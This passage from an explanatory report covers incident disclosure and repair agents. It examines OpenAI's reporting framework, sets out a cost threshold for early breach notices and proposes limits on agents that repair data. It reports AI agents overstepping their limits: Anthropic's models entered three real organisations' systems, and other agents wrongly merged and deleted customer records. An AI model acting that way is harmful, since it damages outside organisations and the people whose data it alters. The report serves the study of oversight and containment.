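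The framework's weakness is that its slow track has no deadline. If the framework had existed on 12 August and OpenAI had treated the Medicare breach as a minor investigation, it would have aimed to publish by 28 August, almost two weeks before it sent the email. But the breach involved a third party, so it would probably have gone on the slow track. OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident would have too, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The cases most likely to have harmed an outsider therefore have no time limit. The framework also lets OpenAI's own staff decide whether to publish. Kwon's later promise of immediate notice partly makes up for this, but it covers private warnings, and nobody outside the company can enforce it. He told the inquiry that OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting.

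### Early notice on uncertain facts, or later notice on firm ones

There are good reasons to delay disclosure. A false alarm wastes the recipient's time, and a company that keeps correcting its account loses credibility. Anthropic explained in July why its models had attacked real organisations, then had to withdraw much of that explanation in September. Other attackers can also learn about a flaw from early publicity before it is fixed.

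These are mainly reasons to delay explanations and publicity. Anthropic's basic finding, that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, remained true after the correction. A private message with the time, the affected system and the known actions reveals nothing to other attackers, and the recipient can often check it faster than the sender. Once its staff started, Services Australia confirmed the flaw in two working days. The recipient may also need to save logs before they expire.

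The trade-off can be put in numbers. Let *q* be the chance that a suspected breach is real, *B* the benefit of an early warning if it is, and *C* the cost of a false alarm. A company should give notice early when:

*qB* > (1 − *q*)*C*

Suppose an agency spends two days responding to a false alarm, and a month's head start on a real breach saves it 40 days of work. Early notice is then worthwhile if *q*, the probability that the breach is real, exceeds 2/42, or about 5%. The threshold is higher if the sender raises so many false alarms that recipients stop reading its messages, which matters for a company that has already notified more than 100 organisations. The company should mark each message as confirmed or suspected and say when it will send the next update.

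The sender of a notice should not assume that anyone has read it until a person replies, and should telephone if nobody replies within a few hours. For a government system, the sender should also copy the national cyber security office, so that the warning doesn't depend on one mailbox.

### Agents that carry out repairs

An agent can speed up almost every step of the procedure. Hugging Face's analysis agents spent hours on work that the company thought would otherwise take days, and OpenAI is using its models to help review about 50 petabytes of data. Repair is riskier than analysis because it changes the data again.

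Suppose a repair agent separates 95% of wrongly merged pairs correctly. For the five pairs in the customer merge, it has about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of making at least one new mistake, and an employee could do the work in under an hour. For 5,000 wrong pairs, an employee who needs ten minutes for each would take 833 hours. The agent might finish in an afternoon but would leave about 250 new mistakes, so it is worth using only if there is a cheaper way to find them than having an employee look.

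A repair agent that uses the same model as the merging agent may also repeat its error. It might again accept the shared switchboard number as evidence of a match and conclude that the Kellers' merge was correct. It should therefore work from a list of pairs that people have confirmed are wrong.

OpenAI's August report announced "automated security testing and remediation", but the measures it lists are all for finding weaknesses, and it gives no procedure for letting a model carry out a repair. The limits that STRATUS places on cloud repairs would also suit customer records, but its automatic undo needs a measure of damage, which customer records don't have. Ordinary code can instead compare each repaired record with the saved copy.

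In the customer merge, the repair agent would need access to ten records, the five merged ones and the five deleted ones. It should have its own login and run identifier, so nobody confuses its changes with the original mistakes. It should not have permission to delete records or send email. It would first propose its changes for the database manager to approve. The software would then run the version check on each record and stop the whole repair at the first mismatch.

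Stopping an agent is better suited to full automation, because people can usually reverse an unnecessary stop. OpenAI is working on software that ends a test if the staff it alerts don't respond within a short time. Notices are much less suited to it. According to Antena 3, OpenAI's legal and security teams used AI for some of the wording and formatting of the email to Services Australia, and people checked the final version and sent it. Kwon had told Parliament that he didn't think the company had used AI for the email, but would check. The notice went unread because of where it was addressed, and nothing suggests that the drafting caused the delay. Whoever approves a notice therefore has to check the recipient as carefully as the text, especially when two customers share a name, such as Maria Keller.
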